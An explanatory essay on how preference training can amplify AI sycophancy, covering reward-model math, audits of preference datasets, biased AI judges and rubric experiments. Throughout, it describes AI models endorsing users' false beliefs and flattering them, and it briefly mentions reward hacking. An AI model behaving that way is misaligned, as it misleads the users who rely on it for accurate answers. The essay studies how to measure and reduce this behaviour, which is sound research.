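Training an assistant against a reward model can make it agree with users more often, less often or about as often as before. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what determines which of these happens. They analysed one model at a time, but their result also applies when several developers train different models on the same reward.

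### From judgments to a reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 as a way to rank items from pairwise comparisons. It gives each answer a score *r*. The probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

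If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. The lead equals the log-odds of winning, log(P / (1 − P)). Training a reward model means finding the scores that make a large set of recorded judgments most probable.

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy using prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. For each such prompt *x* and answer *y*, *A*(*x*, *y*) measures how strongly the answer endorses the belief, from 0 to 1. A model's sycophancy is the average of *A* over these prompts and the model's answers to them. The definition excludes agreement with users who are right, but it doesn't cover all inappropriate agreement, because it also excludes flattery and emotional validation that involve no false belief.

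### How optimization changes the rate of agreement

Once developers have a reward model, they adjust the assistant to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Shapira and colleagues write this as a search for the model π that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the untuned model, meaning the assistant before preference optimization, and KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β is the optimization strength. With a larger β, the model gives up more of its old behaviour for reward. The best solution has a simple form:

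π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z, the average of exp(β*r*) over the untuned model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The change in sycophancy follows in two steps. The new rate of agreement is the untuned model's average of *A* × exp(β*r*), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate, which is the plain average of *A*, gives

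new rate − old rate = [avg(*A* × exp(β*r*)) − avg(*A*) × avg(exp(β*r*))] / Z

The expression in square brackets is the covariance between *A* and exp(β*r*), which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Agreement with a false belief therefore rises if the untuned model's answers that endorse the belief tend to have higher values of exp(β*r*) than its other answers. When β is small, the change in agreement is roughly β times the covariance between *A* and the reward *r*. If each answer either endorses or corrects the belief, this covariance is positive whenever endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The difference between these two averages is the reward gap.

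Under strong optimization, average scores can wrongly predict whether agreement will increase, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the remaining one scores 10. Agreement has the higher average score, and it becomes more common when β is 0.1. When β is 1, agreement becomes less common because the rare correction that scores 10 gets much more weight.

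The same formula applies if *A* is replaced by any other behaviour, so the same reward can strengthen one behaviour and weaken another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), choosing answers with a public reward model from the Skywork family increased sycophancy but reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task.

### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of pairs that are otherwise equal. The log-odds of 62% are log(0.62 / 0.38), so the reward gap is about 0.5. Suppose also that the reward depends only on whether the answer agrees. This is a simplification, since real rewards also respond to accuracy, length and style. The formula then reduces to a rule about odds:

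new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

With an optimization strength of 2, the log-odds of agreeing rise by about 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A model that endorsed a false belief 30% of the time now does so about 54% of the time, and one that started at 10% rises to about 23%.

| Rate of agreement before training | After training, β = 2 | After training, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
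| 2% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

A modest preference among raters can thus have a large effect on a model. The effect is largest for models that endorse the belief in some answers and not in others. A model that almost never endorses it, whatever the user thinks, produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce, and a model that nearly always endorses it can't do so much more often.

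The 62% is illustrative, and audits of real datasets find a bias that varies in size and direction. The result would also change if the two answers differed in accuracy, as they do when the user's belief is false and the agreeing answer is wrong. If raters penalized the error by 0.8 points on the same scale, the net gap would be −0.3, and the model that started at 30% would fall to about 19%. Raters who prefer agreement can therefore still train a model to agree less with false beliefs.

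### What the theory assumes

Shapira and colleagues link raters' preferences to the reward using pairs of answers in which one endorses the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the reward gap.

The gap can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because it averages log-odds rather than wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so poor that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but the gap is about −0.09.

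The Bradley-Terry model may also describe the raters badly. People's preferences among *a*, *b* and *c* can have margins that no set of scores reproduces. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters lean towards agreement but the learned reward leans against it. They also prove a limit on this effect. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap can fall short of the raters' bias by at most about 0.22, so with a bias of 0.5 the learned reward would still lean towards agreement.

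The analysis also assumes unlimited judgments, a reward model flexible enough to fit them and training that reaches the exact optimum, none of which real developers have. Developers who use DPO have no separate reward model, so their case needs a related argument about the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. The analysis takes the untuned model's rate of agreement as given, so it can't explain sycophancy that a model acquired in pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that preference optimization added little or no sycophancy in three families of open models.

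### Why raters might favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters may prefer answers that agree with the user. Raters may find these answers more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's misconception. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data from prompt writers produces more sycophantic models than data from independent raters.

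They have not tested the conjecture, but it is relevant to some widely reused data. The crowdworkers who made Anthropic's HH-RLHF judged answers to their own messages, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged answers to other people's prompts.

The theory applies to both human and AI judges. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human raters with explicit rules or supervision by other models, which might avoid people's biases. But an AI judge that also favours agreement would produce a reward gap in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar Bradley-Terry reasoning to bias from shifts in the raters' own state. It focuses on biases that are correlated between raters, which collecting more judgments from the same people won't average away.

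### Tests with real reward models

To see how often real rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions from Sharma and colleagues' test of factual sycophancy. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly guessing that it can. In others the user challenges an answer the model has already given. Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers to each prompt, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

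The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward favoured the correction on most prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. A model told to support the user may also write in a warmer or more confident style, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for this.

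They then used best-of-N sampling to test whether the gap predicts what optimization does. In this method, a model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. It needs no further training, and a larger N means stronger optimization. The theory's exact counterpart for this method is that the change in agreement equals N times the covariance between *A* and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the untuned model's answers that score no higher than the given one.

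Best-of-N shows the user the top-ranked answer, so the size of the reward gap matters less than it does in training. In the simplified example, any agreeing answer outranks every correction, however small the gap. If a model agrees 30% of the time, the user would see an agreeing answer 76% of the time with N = 4, because a correction would be shown only if all four answers were corrections.

In the experiment, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This result is less surprising because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, although the answers used for sorting came from a different language model. Shapira and colleagues also found that one openly available model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

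Other experiments confirm that the reward determines whether optimization raises or lowers sycophancy. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had OpenChat-3.5 comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, then used a reward model to pick the best of N comments, with N up to 32. As N grew, the comments followed the user's feelings more closely with UltraRM and less closely with Starling-RM, whose training data came entirely from AI judgments. Yet Starling-LM, which developers made by training OpenChat-3.5 against Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. Best-of-N selection and full training can evidently have opposite effects on sycophancy, even with the same reward model.

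Whole rounds of training can also either raise or lower sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama that share a pre-trained model. Sycophantic agreement was about ten times lower in Llama 3.3, which had newer fine-tuning, than in Llama 3.1. In a different pair, DPO made Zephyr, a Mistral-based model, 3.6 times as sycophantic as its starting point.

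### The proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They look for the model that stays closest to the one ordinary training would produce, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the untuned model did. The smallest penalty that achieves this is

λ = (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀)

where M₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) over the untuned model's agreeing answers and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the worked example λ comes to 0.5, which cancels the raters' bias exactly and leaves the first model at 30%. The penalty prevents an increase but doesn't remove the sycophancy a model already had.

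Shapira and colleagues proved this result but did not test it in training. Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy from the reward model's internal activations, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Sycophancy then fell as N grew, even with UltraRM.

Agreement with a false belief is hard to detect because a developer needs to know both that the belief is false and that the answer endorses it, which it may do only through tone or framing. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed the direction associated with user agreement from the activations of five reward models. They could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or accepting other drawbacks.

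Sharing a reward model makes the correction harder to apply. M₁ and M₀ depend on the untuned model's answers and on β, so a penalty that exactly suits one developer's model may be too weak or too strong for another's. The publisher of a reward model could reduce its bias for all its users, but couldn't guarantee that none of their models would become more sycophantic.

### The same push, different final rates

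In the worked example, two developers who train on the same reward with the same strength raise their models' log-odds of agreeing by the same amount, about 1. One model goes from agreeing 10% of the time to 23%, and the other from 30% to 54%, so the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 31. Differences in how often released models agree therefore don't rule out a common source. A fairer test would compare how much preference optimization changed each model's log-odds, but companies rarely release the version from before that step.

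Developers may also choose different optimization strengths, or end up with different rewards from the same data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same judgments with the same settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The difference narrowed with more data and had largely disappeared at about 100,000 preference pairs, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point.

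Fein and colleagues found a similar spread for sycophancy. They tested reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly without a hint, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. Three Skywork reward models, which share a training pipeline, preferred the user's wrong answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. The model with the highest rate was much smaller than the other two, so size may explain part of the difference. In the theory, models get the same push toward agreement because they are trained on the same reward, but a shared preference dataset guarantees only that their rewards were learned from the same data.

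### The same push without shared data

Two developers could also get the same push toward agreement without sharing data. In the theory, the reward depends on how likely a population of raters is to prefer one answer to another. If one developer reuses HH-RLHF and another pays new raters with the same tastes, both arrive at the same reward gap. Deciding whether shared data or shared taste is responsible therefore takes evidence from outside the theory.

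Part of the reason is that the theory assumes unlimited judgments, while a real dataset holds a limited number from particular people and reflects their quirks as well as the tastes they share with everyone else. A developer who reused HH-RLHF would inherit any oddities of the small group of workers who did much of the judging, while a developer who hired new raters would pick up different ones. Models trained on the same data might therefore share unusual patterns of agreement, such as giving way to users on the same few topics, that models trained on separate data would not.

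## What audits of preference datasets find

To audit a preference dataset for sycophancy, researchers label how much each answer in a pair agrees with the user, then check whether raters preferred the more agreeable one. Three research groups have done this with datasets that many developers reuse. All found some preference for agreement, but it was usually modest, and in one dataset it nearly disappeared.

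### Agreement as one feature among many

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, audited the helpfulness part of the company's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, more concise or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They recorded each pair as a row of 23 numbers, with +1 where the first answer had more of a feature, −1 where the second did and 0 for a tie.

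They then used logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these numbers:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is a feature value, and each α is a weight the regression estimates from the data. The method was Bayesian, which here means it began by assuming every weight was close to zero and equally likely to be negative or positive, so a feature got a large weight only if the judgments supported one.

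The regression correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out comparisons. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what a large model could learn from these judgments.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. It remained so when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time or dropped other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted the choice better. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

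No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs and was otherwise equal would win at most about 56% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, roughly half the gap in the previous section's worked example.

The regression weights truthfulness separately, so the weight on agreement applies to answers that GPT-4 considered equally truthful. This makes it less likely that raters favoured agreement only because the users were right. But the feature covers agreement with a user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so it includes harmless agreement, such as respecting a wish for vegetarian recipes, as well as endorsement of false beliefs.

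### Counting wins and losses

To try to separate these cases, Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited three collections of human judgments: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, 41,783 in total. Their automated grader scored every answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6).

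Their main measure is the win-loss margin. Suppose a user writes that cutting out all carbohydrates is the healthiest diet. One answer gently points out that the evidence is mixed and scores 1 for validation. Another assumes the claim is true, offers a meal plan and scores 5. If the rater prefers the meal plan, the pair counts as a win for validation. If the preferred answer scores higher in four of ten such pairs, lower in three and the same in three, the margin is 40% minus 30%, or +10 percentage points. A margin of zero means that the raters showed no overall preference for more or less validating answers.

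| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Preferred answer less validating | Margin | Win rate of the more validating answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, which makes the margins smaller. In the last column, which excludes ties, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena lean towards validation equally, and Community Alignment hardly leans at all.

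A win rate of 59% is close to the 62% in the previous section's worked example. But in real pairs the more validating answer may also be longer, clearer or more useful, and raters may have chosen it for those reasons.

The scale also counts some harmless choices as preferences for validation. A rater who prefers a gentle correction to a blunt one increases the margin, even though both answers correct the claim.

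Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore also counted how often each answer agreed inappropriately, and found much smaller gaps between preferred and rejected answers. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer did so in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 6.4%. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. They describe preferred answers as only slightly more likely to agree inappropriately.

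But ties account for most of this too. In 80 to 87% of pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. When only one did, HH-RLHF's raters picked it 58% of the time, Chatbot Arena's voters 55% and Community Alignment's annotators 50%. Other things being equal, raters who cared about the fault and could spot it would have picked that answer well under half the time. If agreement were the only difference between the answers, then under the rule from the previous section, with an optimization strength of 2, HH-RLHF's 58% would raise a model's rate of inappropriate agreement from 30% to about 45%.

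Raters also disliked the opposite fault, strongly challenging a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers did this, voters picked the other 74% of the time. Training a model simply to agree less would work against this sensible preference.

### How reliable the grader is

These figures depend on an AI grader. The check against three human annotators described earlier covered only the grader's yes-or-no verdicts on inappropriate agreement. The annotators were also co-authors of the study, and they discussed their disagreements before settling their labels.

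In a further check on 99 cases, the grader matched the verdicts of five experts 92.9% of the time. Most of its mistakes confused neighbouring steps of the scale, such as implicit and explicit validation. The margins depend on those steps, so they are less certain than the accuracy figures suggest.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had two more models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade many of the same pairs as the main grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Any two graders agreed on which answer was more validating, or that the two were equal, in only 54 to 61% of pairs. The margins for whole datasets varied less between graders, ranging from +7.1 to +10.6 for HH-RLHF, from +8.6 to +10.2 for Chatbot Arena and from +1.5 to +3.4 for Community Alignment.

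Random grading errors usually pull a margin towards zero, so the raters' real leaning may be somewhat stronger than measured. An error that all three graders share could instead make the leaning look stronger than it is. For example, if they all classed warm, fluent answers as validating, a preference for good writing would look like a preference for agreement.

### When the user is right and when the user is wrong

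A preference for agreement matters most when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the pairs by the validity and subject of the user's claim, and reported only groups with more than 100 pairs.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
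| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the raters' preference for validation occurs when validation is warranted. In all three datasets, when a user states a true fact, raters tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

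The invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena don't fit that conclusion. One such claim might be that a negligent landlord deserves a flood of fake bad reviews. Voters preferred the more validating answer to these claims by 23.4 points, the largest margin in the table, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less validating one.

The size of that margin is uncertain. With about 100 pairs, half of them ties, the sampling error would be roughly 13 points in either direction. The labels are also coarse, because a message with several claims takes the label of its worst one. Chatbot Arena messages contained about 2.5 claims on average, so a message labeled invalid may also make claims that deserve agreement.

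Community Alignment's overall margin is small, but the margins for some types of claim are larger. Among its American annotators, the margin was +10.1 for invalid factual claims but only +3.4 for valid ones, the reverse of what one would hope for. The same annotators preferred responses that didn't validate users' contested claims about themselves, with a margin of −14.2. Each group contains only a few hundred pairs, but the results suggest that the overall margin is close to zero partly because opposite preferences cancel out.

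The grader also labelled how open each user seemed to disagreement, and the margin varied with this. When Chatbot Arena users made valid claims, the margin was +21.8 for those who seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 for those who invited it. When users made invalid claims and invited disagreement, the margin was −3.5, so they slightly preferred to be corrected.

### Validation in requests for advice

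Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader needs a claim to assess, but many people who ask a chatbot for advice don't make one. Cheng and colleagues studied requests for advice in their earlier paper on social sycophancy. They collected 1,404 personal-advice queries from three preference datasets (946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS and 99 from UltraFeedback) and used GPT-4o to label the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

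In the later version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues repeated the audit with 1,445 advice queries and added 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Behaviour | Advice queries: preferred | Advice queries: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

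The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small. The audit also didn't measure whether the validation was deserved. Someone who has just lost a parent may need comfort more than advice, and a rater who prefers the comforting answer in that case is not rewarding sycophancy.

On the ELEPHANT test's advice questions, the 11 models accepted the user's framing in 88% of their answers, while people did so in 60%. If raters had taught models this habit, preferred answers should accept the user's framing more often than rejected ones, but they don't. The habit may come from earlier training, or from raters and graders who didn't notice it.

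Rejected answers can be nearly as validating as preferred ones. On the ELEPHANT test's advice questions, people validated the user's feelings 22% of the time and models 72%. That 50-point gap is ten times the gap between preferred and rejected answers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it suggests a general limit of these audits. They compare two answers to the same prompt, usually both written by models, so if both answers flatter the user, the audit counts a tie and finds no sycophancy.

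The pooled result also provides little evidence about AI judges, because two-thirds of the queries in the earlier paper came from PRISM, which uses human raters, and only 7% came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated.

### Why the datasets differ

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each dataset was collected may explain part of the difference. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users who choose between answers to their own questions, so they may just pick the one they like. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user. Community Alignment was designed to study people's differing values, and its annotators may have thought harder about what a good answer should say.

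This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who write the prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do. But the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF also judged answers to their own messages, and they showed little preference for validating invalid moral claims. One possible reason is that they had less at stake than visitors describing real quarrels. A worker who invents a quarrel to test a chatbot has no reason to want to be told that he behaved well.

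The results for high-stakes claims fit that reading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rated how much harm a model could cause by wrongly agreeing with a claim. The margin rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment.

Nobody has tested the explanation directly, and the datasets differ in other ways. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contain factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, which has far more claims about users. The two datasets' answers also came from different models. Language doesn't seem to be the reason, because the margin in Community Alignment's English-language examples was only +0.7.

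A stronger test would give the same pairs of answers to different groups of raters under different instructions. If the margins changed, the preference for agreement would depend on how developers ask for judgments, and they could reduce it by changing the instructions. If the margins stayed the same, the differences between the datasets would come from their questions and answers.

The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. They did the work at Meta, which trains its own assistants on preference data. Three of them, Smitha Milli, Yasha Sheynin and Maximilian Nickel, had helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best. They published their code. Community Alignment had the smallest margin under all three graders, so the choice of grader doesn't explain its result.

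### Persuasive falsehoods

Most answers in these datasets are ordinary attempts by chatbots to be helpful. Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when a model argues well for something false. They collected 266 common misconceptions. About half came from the TruthfulQA test and a podcast on health myths, and GPT-4 wrote most of the rest. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers ranked the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 gave to each being true, and treated those with the highest probabilities as the hardest.

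Each misconception had three kinds of answer: a short correction with no explanation, a correction that explained the error, and a response that agreed with the user. To make the third kind as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that an Anthropic preference model scored highest.

They then scored the answers with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This model, trained partly on the HH-RLHF comparisons in their regression, scored the sycophantic answer above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

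The 95% figure probably overstates how strongly the model favors agreement. The short corrections gave no reasons, so a preference model that rewards explanation would also prefer the longer answer. Researchers can separate these influences by rewriting an answer to change only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), on biases in preference models, includes instructions for making an answer vaguer, then making the vague version more concrete at about the same length. The resulting two versions differ mainly in how specific they are.

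The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, but it is still a stress test because the researchers picked the most appealing of thousands of sycophantic answers. Few real answers would be as persuasive.

For each misconception, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between the sycophantic answer and the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less consistently as the misconceptions got harder. The workers hadn't written the prompts and had no stated belief to defend, so any sycophantic answer they chose had probably persuaded them or matched a misconception they already held. Using independent raters may therefore remove the bias that comes from wanting to be agreed with, but those raters can still be misled.

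Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss. The researchers acknowledge that some of the claims they treat as misconceptions may be true.

Sharma and colleagues then tested how much the preference model's errors matter when it has many answers to choose from. A version of Claude, told to be sycophantic, wrote 4,096 answers for each misconception, and a preference model picked the best. An ideal preference model that always favours the truth still chose a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, presumably because none of the answers corrected the user. With Claude 2's preference model, the share was about 75%, so for many of these misconceptions it chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

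### What an audit leaves open

An audit examines the labels in a dataset without training a model on them, so it can't establish how a model trained on that data would behave. Claude 2's preference model, for example, learned partly from data in which raters rewarded both agreement and truthfulness. During reinforcement learning against that preference model, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to the user's feelings and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to choose among up to 32 answers from an older Claude model, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often and gave way less to users' wrong suggestions.

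Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so the preference data can't account for all of its sycophancy. HH-RLHF also wasn't the only influence during reinforcement learning, because the preference model had learned from AI judgments about harmlessness too.

A dataset can also teach something broader than its labels seem to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will favour agreement for good reasons, but a model may still learn that agreeing earns reward in general, and could then agree with users who are wrong. These datasets could therefore still teach sycophancy, even though much of the preference for validation lies among valid claims.

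These audits also cover only part of the data developers share. They mostly cover human judgments, so they provide little evidence about newer open models such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose preference data came mainly from AI judges and teacher models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers balance preference data before using it, so that it doesn't reward agreement where the user needs correcting. They did not train a model on data balanced this way, so it is unknown how much less such a model would flatter its users.

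## Experiments with AI judges

A single AI judge can grade answers for many developers, so any bias it has toward agreement could spread to many models. The judge might score agreeable answers higher whatever its instructions. Its rubric might reward agreement without the developer noticing. The judge might also favour answers that resemble its own, which would spread its habits, including sycophantic ones. Researchers have tested the effects of rubrics and resemblance more thoroughly than judges' own preferences.

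### Judges' own preferences

A model that gives in to users in conversation may still be a fair judge. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, on multiple-choice questions. They paired each model's answer with a conflicting one from another model, choosing pairs so that the tested model was right about half the time. In one condition, a user raised the conflicting answer as an objection. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. Models accepted the conflicting answer more often when a user raised it.

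GPT-4.1 judged about half of OLMo 3 Instruct's preference pairs, so the result is reassuring about that data. But nobody expressed an opinion in the side-by-side condition. A judge grading preference data can see beliefs stated in the user's message, which may make it less neutral.

The poem experiment by Papadatos and Freedman comes closer to that situation. They suggest that Starling-RM, which learned only from AI judgments, reduced sycophancy because such judgments may lack the human bias towards agreement. They also note that the model that made the judgments was itself sycophantic, which is a problem for this explanation. Kim and Khashabi's result makes that less puzzling, because a model can be more sycophantic in conversation than as a judge.

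Starling-RM may also have been too small to learn a preference for sycophancy. UltraRM, which had the opposite effect, is nearly twice as large and was trained partly on data from people, so either difference could explain why their effects differed.

Leniency is a better documented weakness. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in AI judges, which reliably accept valid answers but often fail to reject invalid ones. Ordinary voting among several judges doesn't fix this because the judges share the bias. The judges are lenient towards the answer rather than agreeing with the user, but this could still encourage sycophancy. In the theory described earlier, raters who favor agreement can still train a model to agree less with false beliefs if they penalize the error heavily enough. A judge that misses the error applies no penalty, so even a slight preference for agreement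 could train the model to agree more.

A judge's sycophancy may also depend on the subject. When Fein and colleagues had users suggest wrong answers, a reward model from the Allen Institute gave the higher score to the user's answer on 76% of mathematics problems but only 27% of factual questions from PlausibleQA. There are few direct tests of this kind on the GPT-4-class models that developers use as judges, and it is unclear whether newer judges do better.

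### Rubrics that reward agreement

Criteria that sound harmless can also lead a judge to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training copies of one small model against 41 sets of grading instructions.

The researchers started with 3,602 values, such as empathy and thoroughness, from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations between people and AI. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely a judge that overemphasized each value would be to make a model sycophantic. The researchers kept 200 values that were rated highly and used often. Claude then read 20 scenarios, each with one sycophantic and one appropriate answer, and predicted which answer a judge devoted to each value would prefer. On average, it predicted the sycophantic answer 80% of the time. The prompt described how the value might lead to sycophancy, which may have influenced these predictions. From the highest-scoring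 values, the researchers chose 20 that covered different kinds of sycophancy, including supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony.

Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. The prompt asked for grading criteria and didn't mention sycophancy, but many of the criteria rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric gives the highest marks to answers that validate the user's views and takes marks off answers that challenge them. The social harmony rubric favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric. The one for social harmony rewards answers that correct the user even when this causes friction.

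The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored each answer from 1 to 5 under one of the rubrics. The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a judge that only slightly favours agreement can still give an agreeable answer a large advantage. If seven answers score 4 and an agreeable one scores 5, the agreeable answer has an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if the other seven had scored 1.

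After 1,000 training steps, each model answered about 3,300 test messages in which a user made a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. The researchers' automated grader, which didn't see the training rubrics, then flagged inappropriate agreement.

| Rubric during training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Emphasizes the value (average of 20 models) | 39.88% |
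| Neutral (one model) | 37.89% |
| Emphasizes the opposite (average of 20 models) | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the model trained to express the value more often agreed inappropriately than the model trained on its opposite. The average gap was 2.95 percentage points. It was largest for supportiveness (5.98 points), followed by narrative integrity (4.66 points), whose rubric rewards accepting the user's account of events. The gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so it was still widening when training stopped.

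The value-emphasizing rubrics raised the log-odds of agreeing by about 0.08 compared with the neutral rubric, a small effect next to the theory's worked example, in which training raised them by about 1. The differences for individual models were also uncertain. On the seven-point validation scale, the confidence intervals of 38 of the 40 models overlapped that of the neutral model. The strongest evidence of an effect is that all 20 pairs differed in the same direction.

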